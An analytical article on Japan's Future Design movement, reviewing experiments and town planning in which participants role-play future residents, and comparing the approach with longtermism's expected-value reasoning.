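# Future Design: Japan's use of imaginary future generations in planning, and how it compares with longtermism

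## What is Future Design, and does it change what people choose in experiments?

Future Design is a Japanese research and planning movement whose members look for ways to get people to give weight to the interests of those not yet born. In its best-known technique, a form of role play, some or all of the people in a discussion imagine living in a given future year, such as 2060, at their current age. From that viewpoint, they say what they would like people today to do. Members of the movement call these participants an "imaginary future generation". Yahaba, in northern Japan, became the first town to plan this way in 2015, and other towns, companies and the Ministry of Finance have followed. By 2015, researchers had already begun testing the technique on students, with small sums of money at stake.

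### Where the idea came from

In *Beginning of Future Design*, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo dates the idea to a March 2012 dinner at a Chinese restaurant in Amherst, Massachusetts. He had just given a talk on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by refusing. The conversation turned to climate change and public debt, where the people who will bear the burden do not exist yet. Saijo suggested choosing some living people to stand in for them and negotiate, a body he called the Ministry of the Future. Laura Stranlund, his host's wife, replied that the Iroquois had done something similar. This confederacy of Native American nations, also known as the Haudenosaunee, judged decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come.

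Saijo spent that night reading about the Iroquois. The passage he quotes from their Great Binding Law asks for attention to the unborn, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", though it does not mention a seventh generation. *Future Design* (Saijo 2020) traces the movement's ideas to the Iroquois, which simplifies the history a little, because in his earlier account the proposal came before he learned of the precedent. Back at Osaka University, his monthly meeting of young engineering researchers took the name Seventh-Generation Study Group, then Ministry of the Future Project, and finally Future Design.

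The movement hopes to bring out what Saijo calls futurability. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, defines this as the ability to feel happiness by aiming at the happiness of future generations, even if it means giving up immediate gains. His model is the parent who eats less so that a child can eat, and he asks whether people can extend that willingness to those they aren't related to. He distinguishes futurability, a psychological capacity, from longtermism, a moral view about what people ought to prioritise.

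Saijo argues that modern institutions leave this capacity unused. Future people have no money to bid in today's markets for the resources they would like left alone. A mayoral candidate who promised to ban fossil-fuel vehicles and chemical fertilisers at once, for the sake of later generations, would probably lose. Scientists mostly work on what interests them, and Saijo's cautionary example is the Haber-Bosch process, the industrial method of fixing nitrogen. It staved off famine but also supplied explosives for a century of wars and disrupted the planet's nitrogen cycle.

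Economists who design institutions usually take people's preferences as given and look for rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result. Saijo wants rules that change the preferences themselves. This is much more ambitious, and it is harder to test because experimenters have to infer a change in preferences from the choices they observe.

### What happens in a session

*Praxis of Future Design* (Nakagawa, 2024), a manual for organisers, describes the full sequence. Participants first discuss the topic as themselves, a step called "present design" that organisers often drop when time is short. In "past design", they look back about as far as they will later look ahead. They describe how decisions made thirty years ago, for example, shaped the present, and write a message to the people who made them. Finally, they take the role of people living in, say, 2054. They describe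 their lives, sketch the history that led there, and advise people today on what to choose. The exercise can take half an hour, with five minutes in the future role, or six meetings over six months.

Past design is a warm-up, since people find it hard to take on the role of a future person, but it may also affect their choices by itself. Saijo describes an experiment in which 155 people in Kochi, a heavily forested prefecture, ranked policies for its forests. Those who spoke only as present residents favoured recreational woodland before discussion and minimal upkeep after it. Those who first wrote advice to the people of thirty years ago favoured new forest roads to keep forestry going, and they kept to that choice when they later debated as a future generation. Saijo considers the roads the sustainable option, though others might disagree.

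Nakagawa insists that organisers do not press particular values on anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the manual's instruction that the imagined future should be one whose inhabitants feel grateful to the people of 2024. Having to picture that gratitude gives participants a fair hint about how people today should behave.

### The dilemma game

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the role with a game they named the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game. Groups of three play one after another, each group standing for a generation. A group chooses option A or option B and divides the money among its members. For the first group A pays 3,600 yen and B pays 2,700. If the group takes A, both amounts fall by 900 yen for the next group. If it takes B, they stay where they are. (Saijo's English accounts turn these sums into $36, $27 and $9.)

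If four groups play and all choose A, they earn 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all choose B, they earn 2,700 each, or 10,800 in total. A fifth group would face the original choice if the first four had chosen B, but after four As it would have to choose between earning nothing and losing 900 yen. Each group that chooses A gains 900 yen and takes 900 from every later group, so with *n* groups still to come, the total changes by 900 − 900*n*. The total stays the same if one group is still to come and falls if there are more. Since later groups can't repay or punish earlier ones, a group that cares only about its own money always chooses A. Economists to whom Saijo explained the design told him that nobody would choose B, whatever role anyone played.

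Kamijo and colleagues recruited 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014 and analysed the choices of 180, in 60 groups. In 25 groups, nobody had a special role. In the other 35, one member drew a card assigning them the role of an imaginary future person, who had to negotiate "on behalf of the people in the subgroups who follow" but shared in the group's payout like the others. The instructions used the word "subgroups" and never "generations". After talking for up to ten minutes, 7 of the 25 ordinary groups (28%) chose B, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with an imaginary future person (60%).

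By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other two members in groups with a future person favoured B, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. The role also seemed to matter most in groups that included someone less inclined to cooperate. A questionnaire classified students who tended to share and cooperate as "prosocial". Among groups with at least one member outside that category, none of the nine ordinary groups chose B, while 13 of the 21 with a future person did.

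The sample is effectively smaller than 60 groups, because groups could read their predecessors' choices on a whiteboard. They formed only twelve chains, five without a future person and seven with one. The first group in each chain had nobody to copy. Among these first groups, one of the five without a future person chose B, compared with five of the seven with one. That difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but it is based on very few groups. Oddly, two of the seven groups without a future person that chose B did so after four straight As, when the payoff table gave them a loss of 900 yen for B and they could have broken even with A.

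### The game in other places

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran the game in Bangladesh with, Saijo reports, 252 residents of the capital, Dhaka, and 252 of Bogra, a rural area. In Dhaka the future person made no difference: 31% of groups chose B without one and 29% with one. The researchers then gave the role to everybody. All three members first imagined themselves as the next group and stated what they would want the present group to choose. Then they chose again as themselves, and if the two answers differed, a majority vote decided between them. Under this procedure, which the researchers call "future ahead and back", 85% of groups chose B. The participants who used it included somewhat more prosocial people (28% against 20%), but that can hardly account for such a large increase.

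Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) removed the group discussion in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. Each student played alone through 36 situations, which varied what earlier players had done and how many later players could still earn something if everyone kept choosing A. Of the 97 Kochi students in the analysis, 55 played the plain game and chose B 33.7% of the time. The other 42 first said what they would want if they were the next player, and they chose B 44.5% of the time.

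The 15.8% reported in the paper is the gap in percentage points between the two conditions, estimated by a regression that controls for the students' social preferences and other factors. It is larger than the raw gap of 10.8 points because the role-taking condition had, by chance, fewer prosocial students. The evidence is weaker than the roughly 3,500 recorded choices might suggest. When the researchers compared students instead of individual choices, the difference missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.072), though that test did not adjust for the uneven mix of students. The role made the most difference when the resource was nearly gone. As fewer generations had anything left to lose, the predicted chance of choosing B fell from 41% to 27% for students who had not taken the future role, but stayed in the mid-forties for those who had.

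Besides role play, the movement has tried an accountability mechanism, in which decision-makers record their reasons for later generations to read. Saijo reports that in a field experiment in Nepal, 64% of participants chose the sustainable option without this rule and 85% with it, but he gives no sample size. The rule takes little effort and needs no acting. He points out that Japan's 1999 law on access to official information does not require officials to publish such reasons unless somebody asks.

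Toshiaki Hiromitsu of the Ministry of Finance ran a trial closer to a real policy question. Teams of three ordinary people from several parts of Japan chose between postponing a public burden for thirty years or more and sharing it between present and future generations. Of these teams, 83 represented the present and 65 included an imaginary future person.

| Players | What changed | Sustainable choice without it | With it | Reported by |
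|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochi students in threes | One future person | 28% | 60% | Kamijo and colleagues |
| Dhaka residents in threes | One future person | 31% | 29% | Saijo |
| Bogra residents in threes | One future person | 74% | 86% | Saijo |
| Japanese adults in threes | One future person | 72% | 88% | Saijo |
| Kochi students alone | Future role first | 34% | 45% | Shahen and colleagues |
| Nepal | Reasons recorded | 64% | 85% | Saijo |

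Without any intervention, the share of people choosing sustainably ranges from 28% to 74%, a wider gap than any intervention in the table produced. Another trial in Nepal fits this pattern. Saijo reports that 64% chose B in an urban area and 84% in a rural one, and that group discussion barely changed either figure. Who the participants are matters at least as much as the role they are given. A role that raises the share from 28% among Kochi students has far less room to raise it in Bogra, where more people already choose sustainably.

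### Carbon taxes, donations and votes

Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, studied a current policy question in Taiwan instead of a game. In an online survey in 2021, they asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents to imagine taking a time machine to Taiwan in 2050 and to write about the scenery, the air and people's lives there. These respondents then imagined returning to the present and read, "You are now a representative for future generations." The other half did not do this exercise. All respondents then compared four carbon tax schemes with a fifth option that had no carbon tax.

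Respondents who had made the imaginary trip were more likely to prefer each of the four taxes to no tax. The paper gives the effect as 11%, but this again means percentage points, and the estimates range from 11.0 to 12.6. The abstract reports 1,100 responses, while the analysis uses 950, including 481 from the control group. The larger number probably includes the duplicates and other invalid answers that were excluded from the analysis, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

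Most of these taxes required little sacrifice. Each would add NT$11,000 a year to a person's electricity bill, but the most popular scheme also came with a rebate of NT$80,000 per person and a larger economy. The hardest test was the scheme whose revenue went to the treasury, with no rebate and a smaller economy. Most control respondents preferred no tax to that scheme, but the exercise still raised support for it by 12.6 points. However, every respondent received the same NT$50 voucher, so nobody's own money depended on their answers.

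The same paper reports that Shaw and co-authors had earlier tried the technique on donations to environmental organisations and found no increase in people's willingness to give, whether the organisation worked on a near problem such as air pollution or a distant one such as climate change. Kuo and colleagues suggest this was because participants imagined living conditions in the future, but nobody told them to act as representatives of future people or to advise people in the present.

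Other ways of bringing future people into a decision have done worse. One is Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, in which parents cast extra votes for their children. In a laboratory version that Saijo summarises, voters chose between a large reward for the present and an even split with the future. Once some voters held an additional proxy vote, half of the single-vote participants who had backed the split switched to the reward for the present, perhaps because they felt somebody else was now looking after the future. In a survey of 2,000 parents, average donations to an organisation serving future society fell under the same system. Katsuki and Hizen, using the dilemma game with 156 participants, got a less clear-cut result. In simulations built from the participants' votes, B won 9% of the time under ordinary voting and 17% when everyone had a second vote to cast for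 future generations, still well below the 28% that Kochi students reached through discussion alone.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people would agree on fair rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo adapted this idea into a game in which groups of three claimed shares of €21. The game passed to another generation only if the claims came to less than €16. When players knew their generation from the start, six games ended after one generation and two after two. When they first agreed on a division without knowing their generation, four ended after one generation and two after two. The samples are tiny, but the agreement had a clear weakness, because nothing held people to it once they learned their generation.

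### Are participants only doing as they are told?

Participants told to speak for future generations may do so only because they were told to. Kamijo and colleagues concede that pressure to satisfy the experimenter may have inflated the effect, since their participants were Japanese students taking directions from professors. The failures in Dhaka and with donations are compatible with such pressure. Kuo and colleagues' explanation for the donation failure counts against the method as much as for it, because if picturing the future has no effect until somebody adds "you are now a representative", the effect may come from that instruction.

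Some of the evidence doesn't fit this reading. In the Kochi experiment, 10 of the 33 future persons whose final view the researchers could code ended up favouring A, against their brief but in line with their own pay. Their companions moved towards B even though they had no brief to follow. The accountability rule in Nepal shifted choices without assigning anyone a role, and so did two online studies in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), whose hypotheses and analysis were registered in advance. In one of these studies, 1,781 Japanese adults played a hypothetical version of the game alone. The share who chose sustainably was 42% when they knew nothing about the later players, 54% when those players would be Japanese and 27% when they would be Chinese. So people do care about those who come later, but how much depends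 on who they are, which is encouraging for a town planning for its own descendants and less so for global planning.

Whether obedience to the role is a problem also depends on the role's purpose. If the imaginary future person is meant to be an advocate, as a defence lawyer is for a client, obedience is no defect, and the test is whether the advocate persuades anyone else. By that test, Kochi was a modest success and Dhaka a failure. If the aim is futurability, a lasting change in what people care about, obedience is a much more serious problem, especially in versions where everyone takes the role and nobody is left to persuade. The control groups in Kochi and Taiwan had no role to play. A fairer control would give the comparison group an equally demanding one, such as speaking for today's taxpayers.

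Nearly all of this work comes from inside the movement. Saijo co-authored the first Kochi experiment, the Bangladesh and Nepal studies, the one-person game and the studies by Imada and colleagues. The carbon tax survey comes closest to an outside test. It has eight authors at Taiwanese institutions, although they too took the method and its vocabulary from Saijo.

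## What happened when Japanese towns planned this way?

Yahaba is a commuter town of about 27,000 people next to Morioka, the capital of Iwate Prefecture. It had been holding workshops with residents about its waterworks since January 2009, and a national television programme featured this work in October 2014. Keishiro Hara, a researcher at what is now the University of Osaka, then telephoned the town and introduced officials to Future Design. This history comes from *将来世代と共創する矢巾町の未来戦略*, a set of 2022 slides by Ritsuji Yoshioka (吉岡), a town official. Yahaba became the movement's showcase, but it was not a typical town, because it had six years' practice in consulting residents before anyone there took on the role of a person living in 2060.

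### The first workshops

In 2015 the town was drafting a strategy for reviving the local economy and population. Some residents took part as themselves and others as people living in 2060. The groups first worked separately. Then each present-day group paired with a future group to negotiate a joint proposal, according to the University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices*, a list of cases from Hara's team.

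Yoshioka recalls in the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine in 2019 that the present-day groups concentrated on current problems and unmet needs, and looked for solutions within current limits. The future groups proposed longer-term measures, mostly using resources the town already had. The paired groups clashed at the start of the negotiations but reached agreement.

About six months later, researchers interviewed the people who had played future residents. The participants said they had enjoyed the role and felt no conflict between it and their ordinary lives. Yoshioka concludes that they could now think as people of the future "naturally and effortlessly". Self-reports are weak support for that conclusion, especially as the interviews he cites covered only those who had taken the future role.

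In early 2017 Hara's team changed the design so that everybody argued both as a present-day resident and as a future one. The organisers wrote to 1,000 people drawn at random from the register of residents, offered to pay those who took part, and accepted the first 26 who said yes. Two groups planned the town's public housing for 2050 and two planned its public facilities. In January they planned as themselves. In February they put on happi coats, the short jackets people wear at Japanese festivals, and argued as residents of 2050. In March they could choose either viewpoint, but had to give reasons for their proposals and leave advice for the next generation.

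One housing group first proposed rebuilding homes in order of need. When its members imagined themselves as residents of 2050, they pictured a town where the areas away from the station and the hospital were emptying out, and they preferred to consolidate and renovate the existing homes. By March they wanted housing that included childcare and brought different ages together. One of the facilities groups was more optimistic. It imagined a 2050 with more people and better roads, and advised the future that the town would be all right, as before.

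After each meeting the participants rated 33 statements on a five-point scale. When they took the future role, their average agreement that the town's population was a serious problem rose from 4.00 to 4.48, while the figure for welfare fell from 4.62 to 4.39. Agreement that people today are responsible for the issues under discussion rose from 3.25 after the second meeting to 4.00 after the third. These are the strongest results. The team found only "marginally significant" changes, and only on some items, and with 33 items chance would produce a few of those anyway. The importance people gave to different considerations in making policy, such as feasibility or leaving future people room to decide, did not change detectably between meetings.

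The team highlights its finding that present and future viewpoints came to coexist in the same person. In March, 14 of the 20 people who answered gave identical scores to two statements, one about having thought from the standpoint of people living now and the other from that of future generations. But people who tend to agree with most statements would also give matching scores. No group met three times without the future role, so it is hard to tell how much of any change came from the role and how much from discussing housing for a third time.

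### From the workshop into the plan

Yahaba declared itself a "Future Design Town" in 2018. In April 2019 it opened a Future Strategy Office inside its planning and finance division, whose official duties included Future Design. Yoshioka, who had spent two decades in the waterworks and three years in planning, ran the office until March 2022, according to a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications profile. Officials had practical reasons to like the method. Ichioka (市岡), in *「将来世代に配慮したまちづくり」を行うためのフューチャー・デザインの活用*, a case study written with the town's cooperation, reports that ordinary residents' meetings about the future had mostly produced complaints and demands.

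The largest test came in 2019, when the town used residents' workshops to prepare the second half of its comprehensive plan, the document that guides all its policies. The workshops produced 110 proposals. Yoshioka excludes 44 because they concerned individual projects, and counts 55 of the remaining 66 as reflected in the plan, an adoption rate of 83%. As a share of all 110 proposals, the rate is 50%. That is still a good result for a public consultation if "reflected" means something definite, but the word could cover anything from a new programme to a sympathetic phrase, and the town did the counting. It would also help to know what share of proposals from ordinary workshops get into Japanese town plans.

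Yahaba took up proposals one at a time and did not adopt the residents' imagined visions directly. That was probably wise, because the 2017 groups had imagined both a growing town and a shrinking one. It also means officials decided which parts of the imaginary future generations' advice to keep.

In 2023 the officials played the future generation themselves. Between August and November, 21 staff from nine departments reviewed the town's urban master plan in four groups, two representing the present and two representing 2050. After three separate sessions, the groups paired off and agreed on five measures to improve the plan. The review dealt with a conflict between developing the town centre and looking after the rural districts. The University of Osaka team reports that the future groups paid more attention to a possible shortage of workers in the countryside.

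Getting a proposal into a town's plan is an achievement, but it doesn't guarantee that the town will fund it. Yoshioka's slides do not show how many of the 55 proposals the town has since funded or built. They list the evaluation of Future Design among the things to work on next.

### Did it persuade people to pay more for water?

The claim people most often repeat about Yahaba is that residents who imagined themselves in 2060 agreed to a 6% increase in water rates to pay for new pipes. Yoshioka is the obvious person to confirm this, but neither his slides nor his 2019 article gives the size or date of an increase. The chronology they give doesn't fit the story very well.

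The town first asked residents what they wanted from their water service, and the 954 who answered wanted lower rates and safe, good-tasting water. Volunteers, whom the town called "waterworks supporters", said the same at their first workshop. At later workshops they toured purification plants, tasted water and learned what would happen if the town repaired pipes only after they failed. In March 2012 they proposed, of their own accord, adding ¥200 to the charge as a reserve for renewing the system. The town did not hear of Future Design until more than two years later, and Yoshioka himself credits the proposal to good information and two-way discussion.

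He does think the future role added something. An extra ¥200 would pay for only a few hundred metres of new pipe, and he argues that even well-informed residents had been thinking within present-day limits. In the 2015 financial year, the town used Future Design to draw up a business strategy for the waterworks. The supporters, now speaking as residents of 2060, reconsidered the whole structure of charges and discussed how to pay for replacing the pipes every 70 years. They also brought up road maintenance and pavement repair, which Yoshioka had not heard in ordinary workshops.

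The role may have made residents more ambitious about what to pay for, but they were already willing to pay more before they took it. Its effect also can't be separated from that of six years of plant tours and discussion, because the people who took the role were the same supporters. A fair test would have given the role to residents who had never attended a water workshop and compared them with supporters who did not take it.

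A 6% rise in water rates would not be unusual even without Future Design. Itoh (伊藤, 2025), in *料金値上げを円滑に進めることを目的とした市民とのコミュニケーション技術*, cites a forecast that 96% of Japanese water utilities will have to raise their rates by 2046, by 48% on average. Suita, a city of about 380,000 near Osaka, raised its rates by an average of 10.0% in stages from 2016 and by a further 15.2% from April 2020, before its waterworks first tried Future Design in 2022.

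### Suita's water studies

That year Suita's water bureau and Hara's laboratory sent a questionnaire to 2,000 randomly selected households and received 696 valid replies. *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Respondents first answered as themselves, then read two pages about Future Design, imagined living in Suita in 2050, and answered the same questions looking back at 2022.

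| Question | As themselves | As residents of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Are current water rates high? (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | 3.25 | 2.59 |
| Would paying more be acceptable? (1 = definitely, 5 = definitely not) | 2.98 | 2.54 |
| Should Suita share water services with its neighbours? (1 = definitely, 5 = definitely not) | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| How large a rise would be acceptable? | 29.8% | 32.9% |

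The first three differences are statistically significant, but the fourth is not, and only 201 people gave usable answers to that question. People in the future role were more willing to accept a rise in principle, but they did not clearly accept a bigger one. Their ranking of the criteria for choosing which pipes to replace first did not change.

Even the change in principle is open to question. Respondents imagining themselves in 2050 were judging what people in 2022 should have paid, and it is easy to wish that one's predecessors had been more generous. The respondents themselves would have to pay, but the survey ended with the future role and did not ask them again as their present selves. In the Bangladesh experiment where the role had its largest effect, players did have to return to the present and choose with their own money. Everyone in Suita also answered in the same order, so part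 of the shift may have come from reading about the purpose of the exercise and then seeing the questions again.

Fuchigami and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, the roughly two-thirds of respondents who pictured a worse Suita in 2050. Pessimists were more willing to accept higher rates. After taking the future role, optimists raised the increase they would accept from 20.0% to 24.3%, a significant change. Pessimists were already prepared to accept a larger increase, and their figure rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, which was not significant. The abstract describes the future role as particularly effective for pessimists, including in the size of increase they would accept, but the figures don't support that last part.

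*Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer exercise with the bureau's own staff. Fifteen employees, all in their forties or younger, met five times in August and September 2022 in three groups of five. They first drew up proposals as themselves, then studied decisions from about thirty years earlier, including a plan for a reservoir that the city never built because demand was lower than expected. In the last three sessions, they took the role of residents of 2050.

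Their proposals did become more urgent. One group had first asked for more regional cooperation, staff training and better publicity. When its members imagined themselves in 2050, they began by telling the bureau to speed up work on earthquake-proofing. Another group imagined a great earthquake in 2035 and recommended a clear plan for worn-out pipes, with trials of drones and robots.

The staff also rated the criteria they use to judge water policy, with stranger results. In the future role they gave less weight to a safe and stable supply, and more to cost-effectiveness and better service. Hara and colleagues suggest this was because the groups had imagined a 2050 in which many households produce or recycle their own water, so the public supply mattered less to them. If that is right, speculation about technology lowered the priority of safe tap water. Participants can imagine a future that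 requires less of people today, and then base their advice on it. Some ratings also reversed direction between the fourth and fifth sessions, although the staff were in the future role for both.

### Other cities and governments

The University of Osaka team lists 33 examples of its work with governments and companies. In Kyoto in 2019, 25 city employees who had answered an open call met five times to plan for carbon neutrality. They imagined the city in 2050, drew diagrams of how different measures would affect one another, and chose what to do by 2030. Some of their images of 2050 went into a city plan. Also in 2019, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had its younger staff use the method to consider working conditions. The Ministry of Finance set up a Future Design group in 2023. That year, a regional committee on energy and global warming in Kinki, which includes Osaka and Kyoto,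 held a session where participants spoke as if they were living in 2050 and described a three-hour working day. In 2024 the committee created a Future Design subcommittee with members from 22 organisations.

The team also ran a workshop abroad, with 47 students and researchers in Ho Chi Minh City in 2017. In Hamburg in 2026, the Climate Service Center Germany, a research institute, worked with the Osaka team on protecting a neighbourhood from heat. Members of political parties, campaign groups, citizens' initiatives and the city administration met first as themselves and then as residents of 2050. At a third workshop, the institute showed them computer simulations of how far their own proposals would reduce heat stress and emissions. They wrote their recommendations after seeing the results, a check that Suita's water officials did not have for their household water machines.

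### Who gets to speak for the future?

Citizens' assemblies normally draw their members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. Future Design workshops rarely do both. Yahaba's 2017 workshop came close. It sent out 1,000 random invitations but took the first 26 people to accept, which favours people who are keen and available. Of those 26, 18 were women. In Kyoto, in Suita's water bureau and in Yahaba's 2023 review, the people playing future residents were all municipal employees. When Hyogo Prefecture consulted 67 people on its environmental plan in 2024, more than 70% were school or university students.

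This matters less when the workshop only gives advice, because elected politicians still make the decision. But advice from "the people of 2050" has a moral authority that advice from fifteen water officials does not. One Suita group, speaking as residents of 2050, reported that a private operator now ran the water supply. That is a contentious policy, and the real residents of 2050 may not want it but cannot dismiss the people who represented them.

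Saijo would reply that elections don't represent future people any better, since he expects candidates who champion them to lose. In his view, the existing system already excludes future people, just less visibly. This is a persuasive case for trying something new, but it doesn't show that a particular group of volunteers or officials speaks for future people. Towns could easily do more to address that problem by choosing participants by lot and publishing what officials did with each proposal.

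Facilitators are another source of influence. In Yahaba in 2017, town hall staff ran the discussions. The organisers standardised what they said and when, which guards against one group getting more help than another, but not against a push that every group receives. Participants were instructed to advocate for the interests of 2050's citizens, and the organisers used examples such as climate change to explain why this was important. Hara and colleagues report that the facilitators in Suita came from the water bureau's management and reminded employees that they were living in 2050 whenever they went back to speaking from the present. They also handed out a list of keywords that included smart meters and cooperation with neighbouring utilities, and both appeared in the groups' visions. The employees had a similar list when they spoke as themselves, so the list can't explain the whole difference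 between the two roles. But junior staff have reasons to play a role well in front of their managers.

Almost nobody has checked what happened afterwards. The six-month interviews in Yahaba covered how people thought, not what the town did. Ten years is too short to judge a 70-year pipe cycle, but researchers could already measure how many metres of pipe Yahaba replaces each year, how much it has set aside to replace the rest, and whether either figure has risen faster than in similar towns that never tried the method.

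## How does Future Design compare with longtermism's expected-value reasoning?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It grew out of effective altruism, whose followers try to find where their money or careers will do the most good. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, start from how much of human history may still lie ahead. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, as MacAskill notes in *The beginning of history* (2022), and humanity could last far longer if it survives dangers such as engineered pandemics.

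Many longtermists compare projects by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *The Long View*, a collection of longtermist essays, Cargill and John (2021) summarise a conclusion this method can support. If future people matter as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then anyone who wants to do the most good should choose whatever they expect to help the distant future most. Not every longtermist relies on this calculation. In the same collection, the astronomer Martin Rees argues that this is the first century in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere.

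### An invented choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town can afford one of two projects. The first will certainly give the residents of 2060 a total of 1,000 extra years of life. The second lowers by one in a million the probability of a catastrophe that would eliminate a trillion future years of life.

- First project: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected life-years
- Second project: 1/1,000,000 × 10¹² = 1,000,000 expected life-years

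The second project has a thousand times the expected value of the first, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Someone playing a resident of 2060 may never consider it, partly because workshops usually deal with local questions such as housing or water. The role also makes the project easy to overlook, because it assumes that people still live there in 2060. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, the participant is imagining a world where it didn't happen.

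Saijo cites a related puzzle, the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises because who will exist depends on what people do now. Workshop participants can speak for the imagined residents of 2060, but none of them speaks for the people whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born, who would live most of the trillion life-years.

Role play works better for dangers that leave survivors than for those that leave none. The Suita employees who imagined a great earthquake in 2035 treated it as a past event. This made the danger vivid, but it didn't help them judge how likely the earthquake was or how much the city should spend preparing for it.

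### How far ahead, and who decides

Future Design workshops usually look thirty to forty-five years ahead, while longtermists may consider a million years or more. Longtermism therefore depends more on rejecting discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a benefit in 2060 counts for about 37% of the same benefit in 2026, and a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth. Saijo criticises markets for discounting the future, and longtermists reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. But a plan for 2060 can still look worthwhile at 3%, whereas the far future would count for too little to support the longtermist argument based on how many people may live then.

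Expected-value reasoning also allows comparisons that a Future Design workshop would struggle to make. With the right estimates, a donor can compare water pipes with pandemic research in a single unit, such as life-years. Future Design participants can rank options, as people in Kochi did with forest policies, but only those the organisers give them. A town could ask its imaginary future generation to choose between pipes and pandemic research, but the method has no rule for weighing a small, certain benefit against a slight chance of a huge one.

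In a Future Design workshop, residents or officials make proposals and a government decides which to adopt. Anyone with estimates and money can act on expected-value reasoning. Cargill and John tell philanthropists that they "uniquely possess the power, the opportunity and the moral obligation" to protect posterity. Critics find this part of longtermism the hardest to accept. The reviewer in Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) sometimes felt that longtermists lived in a "gated intellectual community". That criticism is less fair to longtermists who want to reform government, some of whom propose letting randomly chosen citizens make more decisions.

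### What the two sides make of each other

Saijo sees futurability as the capacity that makes longtermists' moral concern possible. He cites MacAskill when arguing that markets leave future people out, and he says futurability fits with Ord's work on existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential.

His comparison leaves out expected value, where the two approaches differ most, and also their different views of technology. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review, MacAskill thinks a good future requires continued economic growth and technological progress, even if they require great sacrifices. Saijo uses an invention, the Haber-Bosch process, as a cautionary tale, and he doubts that societies can stop harming later generations unless some people today accept less.

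Longtermists have both praised and funded Saijo's work. Founders Pledge, an effective altruist organisation that advises donors, recommends Saijo's institute at Kochi University of Technology. In *Research Institute for Future Design*, Matt Lerner, head of research at Founders Pledge, argues that the institute is the only research group dedicated to getting future generations included in present decisions, so its findings would probably not exist without it. He adds that it could spread concern for the long term in Japan, since most organisations of this kind are in English-speaking countries. He cites its publications and the results in Yahaba as a track record. The institute hoped to hire two more full-time researchers. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that the institute received funding but does not give the amount.

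The grant is limited evidence for the method. Lerner calls the institute a "big bet" and its approach perhaps "quirky", and he thinks the research could be valuable even if Future Design itself proves impractical, because one insight that other organisations could use would justify the grant.

Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* argues that political representation for future generations would give policymakers more reason to guard against existential risks. It adds that people are easier to care about than an abstraction such as "the long-term future". For Founders Pledge, then, representation is largely a means of avoiding catastrophe. Saijo could count it as a success if a town used Future Design only to replace its water pipes, but this would do very little to prevent catastrophe.

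In 2022, an effective altruist who had worked with Saijo urged students to take up Future Design projects, arguing that committees anywhere could adopt the idea. The same person thought the movement's leaders were overconfident and seemed so focused on the environment that institutions might come to equate caring about future people with conservation. Representatives who relied on intuition might worry about climate change but overlook less familiar dangers, such as nanotechnology, so the effective altruist proposed teaching them about such risks before they started.

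The complaint about overconfidence is fair, given how loosely people tell the story of Yahaba's water rates. The complaint about the environment is less fair, since Yahaba's groups planned housing and a Ministry of Finance official tested the method on a deferred public burden. But teaching representatives about risks creates another problem, because whoever writes the course will influence what the "future generation" asks for.

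### Two outside observers

The public philosopher Roman Krznaric is more enthusiastic. In *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (2020), he calls Future Design a powerful model for reviving democracy and says that participants' "discount rate" falls when they take the future role. This is reasonable as a metaphor, but the dilemma game does not measure a discount rate, because the next group plays soon afterwards. He also repeats the unconfirmed story of Yahaba's 6% rise in water rates.

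Krznaric argues from large numbers too. A graphic from his book *The Good Ancestor*, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has reproduced, compares the 7.7 billion people then alive with an estimated 6.75 trillion to be born over the next 50,000 years, or almost 900 for each living person. A longtermist might use such a figure to decide which project to fund, whereas Krznaric cites the neglect of future people as a reason to set up citizens' assemblies.

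The journalist Sigal Samuel (2021), in the Vox article *What we owe to future generations*, names climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence as extreme risks that future people will face. Samuel presents Yahaba's use of Future Design as one example of a worldwide attempt to work out how to be good ancestors. In Samuel's account, the residents in ceremonial robes argued for far more radical policies than the others and persuaded the whole group. Saijo, however, says that putting the present and the future in separate groups often leads to deadlock.

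### Would a duty to the future be enough?

Longtermists have also designed institutions, such as the futures assembly, a body of randomly chosen citizens with a mandate to represent future generations. The philosopher Tyler John, who has proposed such assemblies with MacAskill, develops the idea in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. He suggests 100 to 600 members, serving single terms of three to five years. The assembly's powers would mostly be to investigate and advise, because governments tend to abolish future-oriented bodies that have too much formal power.

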